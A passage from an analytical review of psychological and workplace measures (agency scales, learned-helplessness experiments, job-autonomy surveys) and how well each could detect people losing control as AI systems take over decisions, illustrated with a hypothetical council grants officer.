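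The scale has worked less well in French than in German. The German researchers found the same two factors, and a one-factor model fitted their data poorly. *Measuring the Sense of Agency* (Hurault, Broc and colleagues, 2020) also found two factors among 517 French speakers, most of them students, but six of the original 13 statements worked badly and were removed. Answers to the remaining seven were not very consistent with each other. On a statistic similar to Cronbach's alpha, the positive subscale scored 0.65 and the negative one 0.53, compared with 0.72 and 0.83 in the second half of the German sample.

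Some of the statements probably failed in French because of their wording. Hurault and colleagues suggest that the phrase "an instrument in the hands of somebody" could make some people think of God and others of a conspiracy. The statement about automatic movements failed in both languages, perhaps because "automatic" suggests a lack of control and "simply" suggests ease.

If people who work with AI every day come to understand "automatic" or "remote controlled" in the statements differently, their scores could change even though their sense of agency had not, which would be a serious problem for monitoring. Ruling this out requires measurement invariance, meaning that the same score reflects the same thing in different groups or at different times. Hurault and colleagues found that it held between men and women, so they could compare the two, and women reported slightly less agency. They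 did not test it between people who use automated systems and people who do not.

All three teams asked some participants to answer again after two months. The published reliability figures look reassuring:

| Version | People who answered twice | Positive agency | Negative agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 91 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| French | 62 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| German | 86 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

These numbers overstate how reliable the scale would be in a monitoring survey, which would use the raw score from each occasion. The French and German figures describe the reliability of the average of a person's two scores, and the Hebrew ones correct for measurement error. Hurault and colleagues also report the ordinary correlations between first and second scores, which were 0.64 and 0.56. Converting the German figures to ordinary correlations gives about 0.53 and 0.54, and a rough conversion of the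 Hebrew ones gives 0.61 and 0.56.

With a correlation of 0.54, a single person's negative score could change by up to about 1.9 points in two months without any lasting change in their beliefs. The officer's score would have to rise from 2.4 to more than 4 before anyone could be confident that her beliefs had changed. Changes are much easier to detect in groups, and in a panel of 300 people who answered twice, an average change of about 0.11 points would be distinguishable from chance.

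The retests do not show whether scores change when people actually lose control. Tapal et al. and Hurault et al. treat stability as evidence that the scale measures a lasting belief rather than a reaction to the moment. That stability is useful in a study of personality, but a warning sign also has to change when people's circumstances do. To test this, researchers would need to give the scale to people before and after they lost control over something important, such as how they do their jobs.

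### Locus of control, self-efficacy and mastery

A much older approach is to measure locus of control, the extent to which people believe that they, rather than outside forces, determine whether they get what they want. Julian Rotter introduced the concept in 1966. In his questionnaire, people choose between pairs of statements. One pair is about whether ordinary citizens can influence government decisions, so the questionnaire is one of the few instruments discussed here that touch on collective institutions. Shorter versions exist, and the German study used one with four questions, but people's answers to the two about outside forces are not very consistent with each other.

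Self-efficacy is people's belief that they are competent to deal with difficult situations. The German study measured it with ten statements that participants rated from 1 to 4. Self-efficacy concerns what people believe they could do if a task were up to them, not whether it is. The grants officer could be certain that she would choose good grants and also know that the system now chooses them. Her high self-efficacy would then be a poor guide to her influence.

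The sociologists Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler introduced the mastery scale in 1978. Its seven statements are about life as a whole, for example "I have little control over the things that happen to me". Unlike the Sense of Agency Scale, it doesn't measure whether people feel that they cause their own movements. A woman who loses her job to an AI system might still feel that she causes her own movements, but agree that she has little control over what happens to her.

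| Measure | What it adds | What it concerns | Length | As an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Control over one chosen event | An action or a task | One question | Can change at once, but also with tiredness |
| Intentional binding | No need to judge one's own agency | A key press | About 160 trials | Impractical, and its meaning is in dispute |
| Sense of Agency Scale | Feeling like the source of one's own actions | Actions in general | 11 statements | Fairly stable in groups; response to lost control unknown |
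| Locus of control | Whether outside forces decide the results | Life, sometimes institutions | From 4 questions | Probably slow to change |
| Self-efficacy | Confidence in one's own competence | Difficult situations | 10 statements | Could stay high as influence falls |
| Mastery | Control over what happens to oneself | Life | 7 statements | Probably slow, with many causes besides AI |

Scores on the general scales are likely to change slowly because they reflect beliefs that people have formed over many years and in many situations. If the officer's job changes but her marriage, health and finances do not, she has good reason to give nearly the same answers about her life. A falling score could still be evidence of a serious loss, but it would probably appear late, and researchers would have to rule out illness, divorce and recession as causes. Answers to questions about task discretion,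 which come from surveys of working conditions, should change sooner. Learned helplessness is measured with separate scales because it is a pattern of passivity rather than a belief about control.

### Agency over decisions

After the AI system began to rank applications, the officer still signed the grants and the money still arrived, but the way she chose the ten businesses changed. Kong (2026), who also led the 2024 experiment on passive movement, distinguishes three levels of agency in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* and argues that psychologists have neglected the decision level. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing something in the world, such as a tone. Action-level agency is the experience of controlling one's body. Decision-level agency is the experience of forming and committing to an intention, as when someone feels "I chose this option" or deliberately holds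 back from acting.

Kong argues for a separate measure because AI can influence a decision before the person acts. A chatbot can affect which options seem important, how the trade-offs look and which reasons sound convincing. Books and experts influence decisions too, but a chatbot adapts to each reply while the person is still making up their mind. A measure based on key presses and tones would not detect this influence, because someone could carry out a choice with complete physical control, and see the expected result, without having done much of the choosing.

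Kong's paper is conceptual and presents no data. One of its predictions is that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of decision-level agency but leave measures of outcome-level agency unchanged. To test this, Kong proposes comparing choices people generate themselves with choices they adopt after an AI agent strongly suggests them.

However, decision-level agency, as Kong defines it, is still an experience, so the prediction can hold only if people notice that a choice was not entirely theirs. They may well notice this when the system makes a strong suggestion, but they are less likely to when it has left forty applications off the first page without any notice. Kong cites an experiment in which people reported about as much agency over a tone when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had. This supports the idea that people can experience purely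 mental acts as their own. It also suggests that the experience depends on what people believe about the cause, and the officer may believe that the ranking only saves her time.

Even so, the distinction would improve a questionnaire. A survey could ask the officer both whether she approved the grants and whether she worked out for herself which businesses deserved them. In the spring she might say yes to the first question and hesitate over the second. Psychologists do not yet have an established scale for this, so the wording would need testing.

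### Brain activity as a real-time measure

People usually fill in questionnaires after a task, by which time they may have forgotten moments when they felt less in control. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, looked for a continuous measure. They reanalysed recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG) from 27 people who had played a card game in which they turned over cards to win points and tried to avoid the losing ones. The experimenters had fixed the order of the cards and told the players about an AI-based system that did not exist. Before one session, they said that it would read the players' brain activity and play inaudible sounds to sharpen their visual processing. Before the other, they said that it was off.

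Villa and colleagues measured the strength of players' brain waves in two frequency bands, alpha and low beta. Both were slightly weaker, by 0.13 and 0.15 units, when players thought they had no AI help. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign that believing in AI assistance reduces people's sense of agency.

That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The questionnaire results cover whether the imaginary assistant made the game easier or the player more confident, among other things, but they include no rating of agency, so the brain waves can't be linked to how much agency these players felt. It is also unclear whether their sense of agency rose or fell. An earlier study that Villa and colleagues cite linked a stronger sense of agency to stronger waves in both bands, which would mean that players felt more agency with the imaginary assistant. The paper's discussion also partly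 contradicts its results by describing the waves as weaker with assistance.

Winning affected alpha waves much more than the assistant did. The waves were 1.38 units weaker after a winning card than after a losing one, about ten times the difference that the researchers attribute to agency. In an office, good news could easily hide any change related to control. In a convincing test, researchers would ask people to rate their sense of agency at intervals during the task, vary how much control they really had, and check whether brain activity followed the ratings when winning and losing were held equal.

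### Agency, control, ownership and authorship

Studies of AI often ask about several related feelings, and it is not obvious that people can distinguish them. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, reported on a system for making images, stories and videos. Before it generates anything, it displays the assumptions it has drawn from the user's request and offers questions to clarify them, so that the user can correct it. Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried the system for half an hour. They then rated its effect on four feelings, where 1 meant diminished, 3 unchanged and 5 augmented:

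| Feeling | What it means in the study | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Being in control of one's actions and their outcomes | 4.09 | 0.84 |
| Control | Being able to direct the creative process | 3.89 | 0.69 |
| Ownership | The work feels like one's own | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Authorship | Being willing to take public credit | 2.75 | 1.13 |

Agency and control are hard to separate in this study, which defines agency as a feeling of control. Their averages differ by 0.2 points, which is negligible with eight people. When asked what sense of agency meant to them, six participants mentioned control over the process, four mentioned control over decisions and three mentioned ownership. One participant said that agency, ownership and control all seemed similar.

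Ownership looks more distinct. On average, participants thought that the system had increased their control, but while half reported a strong sense of ownership, others felt almost none. One participant had chosen between options at every step, yet felt no ownership of the final product and was no longer sure it was what they had originally wanted. This is close to what Kong means by a loss of agency over decisions. A question about control might have missed it, since the participant had been making choices throughout.

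But different averages do not prove that people are reporting different feelings, because participants might have used a stricter standard when they rated authorship. To settle this, researchers would need several questions about each feeling and a few hundred respondents, so that factor analysis could show whether the answers form four groups or fewer. They would also need a comparison group, because everyone in this study used the new system and compared it with their usual tools from memory. The ratings therefore cannot show how much of the apparent gain came from the system rather than from novelty or loyalty to colleagues.

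Until someone runs that larger study, a survey could reasonably treat agency and control as one thing and ask about ownership separately. Authorship is a weaker warning sign because people may answer according to their formal role. The participant who found the other three feelings similar said that authorship did not really change, "because I am still the author regardless". The grants officer, who signs every award, could give much the same answer.

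## Can learned helplessness be measured in people who use AI?

People who have experienced events they could not control sometimes stop trying to influence later events, even when they could succeed. This is called learned helplessness. It could be useful for monitoring because researchers can observe whether people try, instead of asking how much control they feel they have. But people also stop trying because they are tired or depressed, or because the effort isn't worth it, so researchers need a way to show that a lack of control is the cause.

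### The three-group experiment

*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes a design first used on dogs in 1967. The researchers strapped eight dogs into a hammock, one at a time, and gave them electric shocks that each dog could end by pressing a panel with its nose. Eight more dogs received shocks of the same number, length and pattern, but pressing the panel did nothing. Another eight received no shocks. A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box with a barrier across the middle, where it could escape a shock by jumping over. The dogs that had been able to stop the shocks and those that had received none jumped readily. Six of the eight that had been unable to stop the shocks never escaped.

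Both groups of shocked dogs received the same shocks and differed only in whether they could end them, so pain or exhaustion can't explain why one group was more passive. Comparing only shocked and unshocked dogs could not have ruled out those explanations.

Maier and Seligman also give an exact definition. An outcome is uncontrollable if, for every act available,

P(outcome | act) = P(outcome | no act)

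A dog has some control over its food if it gets food half the time after pressing a lever and a fifth of the time without pressing it. It has no control over shocks that end at the same moment whatever it does.

Losing control did not make every animal passive. Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly a third later escaped as efficiently as untreated dogs. About 5% of untreated dogs also failed to learn to escape. As a warning sign of lost control, passivity would therefore have missed many of the shocked dogs and wrongly flagged some untreated ones, even though the conditions were much harsher than office work.

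### From dogs to students

*Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (Hiroto and Seligman, 1975) adapted the design for 96 American students. Some heard 45 bursts of loud noise that they could stop by pressing a button four times. Others heard the same bursts, but their button did nothing, and a comparison group just listened. In a parallel version, students tried to work out which feature of a pattern was correct. Some got problems that had no answer, and the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" according to a fixed schedule.

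The students then faced a new task that they could master. Half had to stop a noise by sliding a knob from side to side. The others had to solve 20 anagrams, all scrambled in the same order, so that "habit" became BIATH and "triad" became IARDT. The researchers recorded each student's average time per anagram, how many anagrams they failed to solve within 100 seconds, and how many they needed before they could solve three in a row in under 15 seconds each. They used similar measures for the noise task.

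Hiroto and Seligman combined two kinds of training with two kinds of test, making four experiments. In three of them, students who had lacked control did worse on most measures. In the fourth, which used insoluble problems followed by anagrams, the difference was not significant. They repeated that experiment with four insoluble problems instead of three and found an effect. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because each group had only eight students and the first attempt had found no significant difference. The finding that an unstoppable noise made students worse at anagrams is more impressive, because the two tasks have little in common.

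In questionnaires from this experiment, students who had lacked control said that they had been unable to solve the first task and felt more frustrated by it than the other students did. But they did not report trying any less on either task. This matters for monitoring because a survey that asked only about effort would have missed a problem that was found by timing the students. The students also knew that both tasks belonged to one experiment, so Hiroto and Seligman could not tell whether any helplessness lasted after the students left the laboratory.

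### Learning to have control

Maier and Seligman originally thought that animals learn that nothing they do matters. In 2016 they reversed this view. They now hold that passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and that animals instead learn that they have control.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, most of which comes from male rats. A long series of shocks strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which leaves the rats fearful and passive for two or three days. If a rat can end each shock by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quietens those cells. When researchers silenced this prefrontal region, rats still learned to turn the wheel, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had no control. When researchers activated the region in rats that had no control,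 they later escaped normally.

Rats that had been able to stop shocks in adolescence also coped better with inescapable shocks 56 days later. Earlier control protected them against a different threat too, defeat by another rat. Some evidence from people is similar. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, participants tried less often to avoid an unpleasant sound after repeated trials in which nothing worked, and having control in a new setting restored their efforts. The reversal is not settled, and *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on it, argues that there is still too little evidence to deny that helplessness is learned.

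The two theories have different implications for people who have never worked without AI. Imagine a grants officer who joins the council after the system has started picking the businesses. She has not suffered a series of bad events that she could not affect, so under the original theory she has no reason to become helpless. Under the revised theory, her older colleague learned from years of choosing grants that she could affect what happened, and the new officer may not have learned this. If the system began to make serious mistakes and complaints piled up, the new officer might be more likely than her colleague to do nothing.

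A survey designed to detect falling scores would miss her, because her score would have been low or untested from the start. Researchers would need to compare her with people who started the same job at the same age before the system arrived. But this extrapolates a long way from experiments that gave rats electric shocks. If protection against helplessness transfers between situations as widely as it does in male rats, she may have gained plenty from school, sport or bringing up children.

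Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but being able to stop the shocks did not protect them. Baratta and colleagues found that the females relied on a brain system for habits, and that control did protect them when a drug shifted them to the system that tracks what an action achieves. Nobody knows whether people show the same sex difference. But if habitual control protects people less, routinely approving the AI's picks would prepare them poorly for when it fails.

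### What helplessness questionnaires measure

Researchers who study AI use have mostly measured helplessness by questionnaire. Two of the 2026 student studies used a 14-statement version of the Learned Helplessness Scale. Students say, for example, whether their results fail to improve "no matter how hard I study", and whether their efforts have much influence on their academic success.

These statements cover only part of the concept. The review *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* describes helplessness as a perceived lack of control that persists even though control might still be possible. A student with an undiagnosed reading disorder, whose marks do not improve however much she studies, would agree with both statements and be right. She would score the same as a student who could improve but has stopped trying. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to know what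 happens when each of them tries.

A second kind of questionnaire measures attributional style, or how people habitually explain what happens to them. It derives from *Learned helplessness in humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978), which revised the theory to explain why people react so differently to the same setback. Respondents typically imagine an event, name its main cause and rate how internal, stable and global that cause is. A business owner whose grant application fails might decide that she is hopeless at everything, which is an internal, stable and global explanation. Or she might decide that the fund was short of money this year, which is external, temporary and specific. The revised theory predicts wider and longer-lasting helplessness from the first explanation. The questionnaire therefore measures how vulnerable someone is to helplessness, and their score could stay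 the same while an AI system took away their influence.

Both kinds of questionnaire may also pick up depression. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), depressed students who had not been given insoluble problems had similar trouble with anagrams to nondepressed students who had. *Learned helplessness, depression, and anxiety* found that success or failure at a skill task changed depressed people's expectations less than other people's, as if they thought the result had little to do with what they did. Anxiety alone had no such effect. Someone who thinks this way would probably also agree on a questionnaire that studying makes no difference. If helplessness scores rose after a company introduced AI, the increase could therefore reflect a rise in depression that AI didn't cause.

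Low confidence is at least as serious a problem, because helplessness scores can reflect it more than they reflect AI use. Ayyildiz (2026), in *Academic self-perceptions and AI use among health professions students*, surveyed 650 students in Türkiye. Helplessness correlated at 0.56 with feeling like an impostor, at 0.53 with feeling academically incompetent, and at only 0.34 with how often students used AI. A combined measure of how students saw themselves academically correlated with helplessness at −0.65. By itself, that measure accounts for about 42% of the variation in helplessness scores (0.65²), compared with about 12% for AI use (0.34²).

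### AI dependency and helplessness among students

Cui and Khan (2026), in *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education*, tested whether reliance on AI makes students helpless and thereby reduces their interest in learning. They surveyed 457 students at six Chinese universities that used generative AI in their courses. The students completed the helplessness scale, a 15-item scale of AI dependency adapted from a test for internet addiction, and a measure of intrinsic motivation (the enjoyment of learning for its own sake).

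Students one standard deviation higher on AI dependency tended to report helplessness 0.61 standard deviations higher. The standardised coefficient from helplessness to motivation was −0.47, so the indirect effect of dependency on motivation through helplessness was −0.29 (0.61 × −0.47). This effect was about a quarter weaker among students who rated their understanding of AI as high than among those who rated it as low. Most of the association therefore remained, although Cui and Khan conclude that such understanding can prevent helplessness altogether.

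Some of the 0.61 may come from overlap between the questionnaires. One item on the dependency scale asks students whether others have told them they cannot work or think without AI. Students who feel generally incapable might agree with that item as readily as with statements about helplessness.

The larger problem is that Cui and Khan surveyed the students only once. If two things are related only through helplessness, the correlation between them should equal the product of their correlations with helplessness. In this survey, helplessness correlated at 0.58 with dependency and at −0.51 with motivation, and the product is −0.30. But at least three different explanations give that same figure:

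| What causes what | Predicted correlation between dependency and motivation |
|---|---|
| AI dependency → helplessness → low motivation | −0.30 |
| Low motivation → helplessness → AI dependency | −0.30 |
| AI dependency ← helplessness → low motivation | −0.30 |

The actual correlation was −0.28, which fits all three about equally well. In the bottom row, AI does no harm. Students who already feel helpless turn to it for help, and they also enjoy their studies less. Cui and Khan acknowledge that the direction of causation is unknown and may run both ways.

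Other researchers started from the opposite assumption. Ayyildiz treats helplessness as a reason for using AI, perhaps because a chatbot is patient and does not judge. When the analysis also controlled for students' loneliness while learning and their view of themselves, the coefficient from helplessness to AI use was only 0.12 to 0.14. Yilmaz (2026), in *The psychological mechanisms and behavioral determinants of academic integrity*, surveyed 1,045 Turkish undergraduates and likewise treated AI as something that helpless students use to compensate. More helpless students were more inclined to cheat, and those inclined to cheat reported more dishonest use of AI. These studies were also one-time surveys, so they do not show that helplessness comes first either.

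The wider literature has the same weakness. *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 studies and described the evidence as varied and mostly non-causal. Some studies linked AI to stronger self-regulation and others to dependence, and the difference lay largely in how students used it. In some studies, confidence rose along with dependence, so a fall in confidence would be an unreliable warning sign.

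Cui and Khan suggest that universities could use a helplessness test as an early warning of lost motivation. To support that use, researchers would have to survey the same students at least twice and check whether helplessness in September predicted lower motivation in June among students who had started out equally motivated. To show that AI was the cause, they would also have to give AI to only some of the students, chosen at random.

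### Does using AI count as losing control?

Maier and Seligman count an outcome as uncontrollable only if nothing a person could do would change its probability. By that definition, a student who gets good essays from a chatbot has not lost control. Suppose she has a 90% chance of a good mark if she gives the question to the chatbot and a 40% chance if she doesn't. Her own reading may no longer matter, if her chance with the chatbot is 90% whether or not she opens the book, but she still controls the outcome by choosing whether to use the chatbot. A good mark is also not an adverse event.

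Cui and Khan argue that success can also produce helplessness, if students come to believe that the AI earned their marks. According to Baratta and colleagues, Maier and Seligman originally predicted that giving animals food regardless of what they did would also interfere with learning. The revised theory gives Cui and Khan's idea less support, because it holds that prolonged adversity triggers passivity. A student might say that her effort has little influence on her marks because she doesn't need to make any, while still being sure that she would pass if she had to study. The questionnaire would not distinguish her from a student who thinks effort is futile.

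Automated decisions that people cannot appeal fit learned helplessness better. For example, a council's system might rank a café owner's application near the bottom every year. She rewrites it, adds financial accounts and phones the office, but the system scores only her postcode and turnover, and nobody opens her file.

| Case | Is the event bad? | Could the person change it? | Evidence that passivity had carried over |
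|---|---|---|---|
| Student whose chatbot writes good essays | No | Yes, by asking or not asking | She gives up on exam questions she could answer |
| Grants officer who can overturn picks | Only when a pick is wrong | Yes | She leaves an obvious mistake alone |
| Café owner with no appeal | Yes | No | She doesn't apply to a fund whose staff read every file |

A person may be able to influence a system without seeing how it works. If the system did reward detailed accounts, the café owner would have some control, but she might never discover it from one unexplained rejection a year. An explanation could therefore help her even if the scoring stayed the same.

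How a café owner explains her rejections also matters. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, depressed students did much better at anagrams when they blamed their earlier failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. The café owner may likewise keep applying elsewhere if she blames the algorithm, but stop if she concludes that her business is no good.

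### Persistence after AI help ends

The most direct recent evidence on giving up comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants were given 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension instead of fractions.

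| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI | Effect on skipping (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.10, not significant |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Participants had to solve at least three of the first 12 problems to be included, which was easy with the AI's help. Exclusions removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it at the same point as the AI, so that both groups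 lost a source of help.

The difference in skipping then became too small to distinguish from chance. There may still have been an effect, because reliably detecting one of 0.10 standard deviations would take more than 1,500 people per group. The average difference across the second and third experiments, weighted by their size, is about 0.17 standard deviations. The fall in unaided performance is better established, since it was significant in all three experiments.

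Liu and colleagues suspect that the effect on persistence depends on how people use AI. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed from the start. People in the AI group who said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, although neither had help from AI. The most likely explanation is that more capable or determined people chose not to use it, even though the groups' scores on the short pretest did not differ significantly.

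Counting skipped problems has a clear advantage over a questionnaire, because it doesn't depend on people noticing or admitting that they have stopped trying. Hiroto and Seligman's students did not report any drop in effort. Counting skips is also quick, and researchers can repeat it with new problems. But people may skip for reasons other than low motivation. They skip hard problems more often, and the last problems were probably harder for the AI group, because many people in it had practised few or no fraction problems, while the comparison group had just practised 11 or 12 without help. Skipping could also have been a sensible way to save time, since pay was guaranteed.

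The explanations that Liu and colleagues offer do not involve helplessness either, because they do not require people to believe that their efforts are useless. People may get used to instant answers, so that ordinary work feels slow, or they may never find out what they can do alone. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect might grow with daily use or disappear within hours. It also might not extend to other situations, since someone who gives up on fractions might still contest an AI system's decision to refuse her a mortgage.

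Adapting the dog experiment would help separate these explanations. One group would request AI solutions whenever they wanted. Each person in that group would be matched with someone in a second group, who would see the same solutions at the same times but have no control over them. A third group would work without help. Everyone would then try new problems alone. If the second group gave up more often than the first, lack of control would be part of the cause. If both gave up equally often, and more often than the third group, lost practice or a taste for quick answers would be enough to explain it.

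## How are autonomy and meaning at work measured?

Surveys of working conditions reach far more people than laboratory experiments do, and researchers in Britain and France have repeated theirs since the 1980s. The surveys include descriptive questions about the job itself, such as who decides the pace of work, and evaluative questions about how the job feels, such as whether it seems worthwhile.

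Descriptive questions come closer to measuring actual influence because someone else could check the answers. A colleague or the system's log could show that the grants officer is wrong when she says that she decides which files to open first, but not when she says that her work feels worthwhile. The OECD's (2017) guidelines on measuring working conditions recommend concentrating on features of a job that a third party could evaluate, even when workers report them. The OECD prefers to ask workers because regulations and official records show how work ought to happen, which may not be how it happens. On paper the officer chooses among sixty applications, but she may be the only person who knows that she reads twenty.

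Descriptive answers can still be wrong, because the officer cannot report what the summaries left out, and a bad week might make her job seem more restricted than it is. But evaluative answers also depend on her pay, her colleagues and what she hoped for when she took the job, so they can change, or stay the same, for many more reasons.

### The Job Diagnostic Survey

In *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, Hackman and Oldham (1974) separated questions about the job itself from questions about workers' feelings. They wanted to help employers redesign dull jobs and find out how changes, including new technology, affected the people who did them. Workers first describe their job, with instructions not to use this part to show how much they like it. Statements about feelings, such as "The work I do on this job is very meaningful to me", come later.

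The descriptive part covers five main characteristics, each rated from 1 to 7:

- **Skill variety:** how many different skills the job requires.
- **Task identity:** whether the worker completes a whole piece of work or only a fragment.
- **Task significance:** how much the work affects other people.
- **Autonomy:** how much freedom the worker has to schedule the work and choose how to do it.
- **Feedback:** how clearly the work itself shows whether she is doing it well.

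In Hackman and Oldham's theory, the first three make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results, and feedback lets them know what the results are. So even in a theory designed to explain motivation, autonomy and meaning have largely separate causes. The five ratings combine into one score:

Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

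The score ranges from 1 to 343 (7 × 7 × 7) and averages about 125. An engineering maintenance job scored 260. A job processing cheques in the back room of a bank scored 30, and would have scored lower if handling other people's money had not made it fairly significant.

The table shows how the grants officer might rate her job before the AI system arrived and in the autumn, when the system picked the grants. The last column adds a dashboard that shows her how the funded businesses are doing.

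| | Before | Autumn | Autumn with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Task identity | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Task significance | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Feedback | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Motivating potential | 108 | 45 | 90 |

Her score falls by more than half without the dashboard but by only 17% with it, although she loses the same amount of autonomy in both cases. Later research has also not supported multiplying the ratings together. Anyone watching for disempowerment should therefore track the autonomy rating by itself.

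That rating comes from only three questions, and its reliability for one person is a modest 0.66. Hackman and Oldham advise against using the survey to assess an individual's job, but estimate that the average rating from five or more people in the same job has a reliability above 0.85. They also warn that answers are easy to fake. Someone who thinks her manager will read her answers might exaggerate her autonomy to seem important, or understate it to get the system removed. Anonymous answers would reduce that risk. A short form of the survey takes about ten minutes, so the same workers could complete it repeatedly.

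### Task discretion in Britain

Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, which began in 1986, has a narrower measure. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, describes its four questions about task discretion. Workers say how much influence they have over their effort, choice of tasks, methods and quality of work. "A great deal" scores 4, "a fair amount" 3, and the two lower answers 2 and 1. The researchers average the four scores, round the result, and count a 4 as high task discretion. In 2024, 34% of employees had high task discretion, down from 44% in 2012.

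Rounding workers' average scores can delay a warning. Suppose a worker answers "a great deal" to all four questions one year and "a fair amount" to two of them the next. Her average falls from 4 to 3.5, which still rounds to 4, so she stays in the high group although her unrounded average has fallen. A worker whose average falls half as much, from 3.5 to 3.25, leaves the group. Researchers who want early warning should therefore publish the average as well as the percentage of workers in the high group.

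These questions suit the grants officer better than statements about feeling like a robot, but they might not detect the effect of the ranking. In the spring she still decided how hard to work, how to compare the twenty files she read and what counted as a good application, so she could truthfully have answered "a great deal" to most of the questions. None of them is about who decides which options a worker sees, so, like a decision-share count, they can miss an AI system's control of the agenda.

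The survey also covers influence beyond a worker's own tasks. In 2024, 74% of employees said that management held meetings where they could express their views, but only 28% reported much say over organisational decisions that affected their work. Asking workers about their influence therefore reveals a gap that a count of meetings or a record of formal rights would miss. Their answers do not prove how much influence they had, since people may not hear when a comment changes a manager's mind.

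### Autonomy as a feeling

Psychologists who use self-determination theory define autonomy differently, as the feeling of acting willingly. According to the theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, people need autonomy, competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others) to flourish.

An older questionnaire, the *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction at Work Scale* (2019), mixes this feeling with descriptions of the job. Its autonomy score averages seven answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the statements are about whether workers can decide how to do their jobs, and another is "When I am at work, I have to do what I am told". The score also includes whether people feel pressured, whether they can be themselves and whether others consider their feelings. If the officer's two answers about deciding how to work each got worse by three points, while an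 easier workload and a kinder manager improved her answers about pressure, being herself and having her feelings considered by two points each, her autonomy score would not change.

*Capturing autonomy, competence, and relatedness at work* (Van den Broeck, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2010) developed a more consistent scale by removing statements about working conditions and keeping those about experience. The paper points out that an employee can follow a supervisor's request and still feel autonomous if the supervisor has given a good reason for it. One of the scale's six autonomy statements is "If I could choose, I would do things at work differently", and agreeing with it lowers the score. An officer who agrees with the system's picks would disagree with that statement and score well. This is sensible in a study of wellbeing but a serious weakness in a warning sign, because a persuasive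 system could take over her decisions without lowering her score.

The scale's correlations with other measures point the same way. Van den Broeck and colleagues compared workers' felt autonomy with their descriptions of how much they could decide for themselves, and with their job satisfaction:

| Correlation of felt autonomy with | 170 employees of a Belgian HR company | 261 Dutch call centre agents |
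|---|---|---|
| Being able to make decisions at work | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Felt autonomy was more closely related to liking the job than to having a say in it. Workers' reports of how much say they had account for only about a fifth of the variation in felt autonomy (0.45² = 0.20).

Competence scores could reveal even less about a loss of skilled work. Among the call centre agents, feeling competent was barely correlated with how much the job used their skills (0.10). Someone can feel fully competent at a job that has become easy. In the autumn, for instance, the officer might agree that she masters her tasks because they now require so little skill.

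However, feelings of autonomy did predict whether people later left their jobs. Six months after the call centre agents answered the questionnaire, 80 of the 261 had left, three-quarters of them voluntarily. Agents who felt more autonomous were less likely to leave, with an odds ratio of 0.37. If that figure refers to one point on the five-point scale, as is usual, each extra point went with about 63% lower odds of leaving. Competence and relatedness scores did not predict who left. A subjective measure can therefore give early warning of an event that employers can count. But resigning can be a way of using one's influence rather than losing it, and people who feel controlled but cannot afford to leave would not appear in the turnover figures.

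*Capturing autonomy, competence, and relatedness at work* (Tiffin, Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) has since examined an English version of the scale, so British or American researchers would not need a new translation.

### Meaning without control

Meaningful work is work that the person doing it finds worthwhile and purposeful. The Work and Meaning Inventory measures it with ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Work as Meaning Inventory* (Steger, Dik and Duffy, 2012) divides the statements into three groups. Four are about finding a meaningful career or a satisfying purpose. Three are about understanding oneself and the world through work, such as "My work helps me make sense of the world around me". The other three are about serving a greater good, such as "I know my work makes a positive difference in the world".

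None of the ten statements is about control. Steger and colleagues first tested the inventory on 370 university employees and found that scores helped predict job satisfaction and self-reported absence, even after they accounted for more familiar predictors, so it seems to capture something real about people's working lives. But the grants officer might give the same answers all year, because the money still reaches struggling businesses and she still believes in the scheme.

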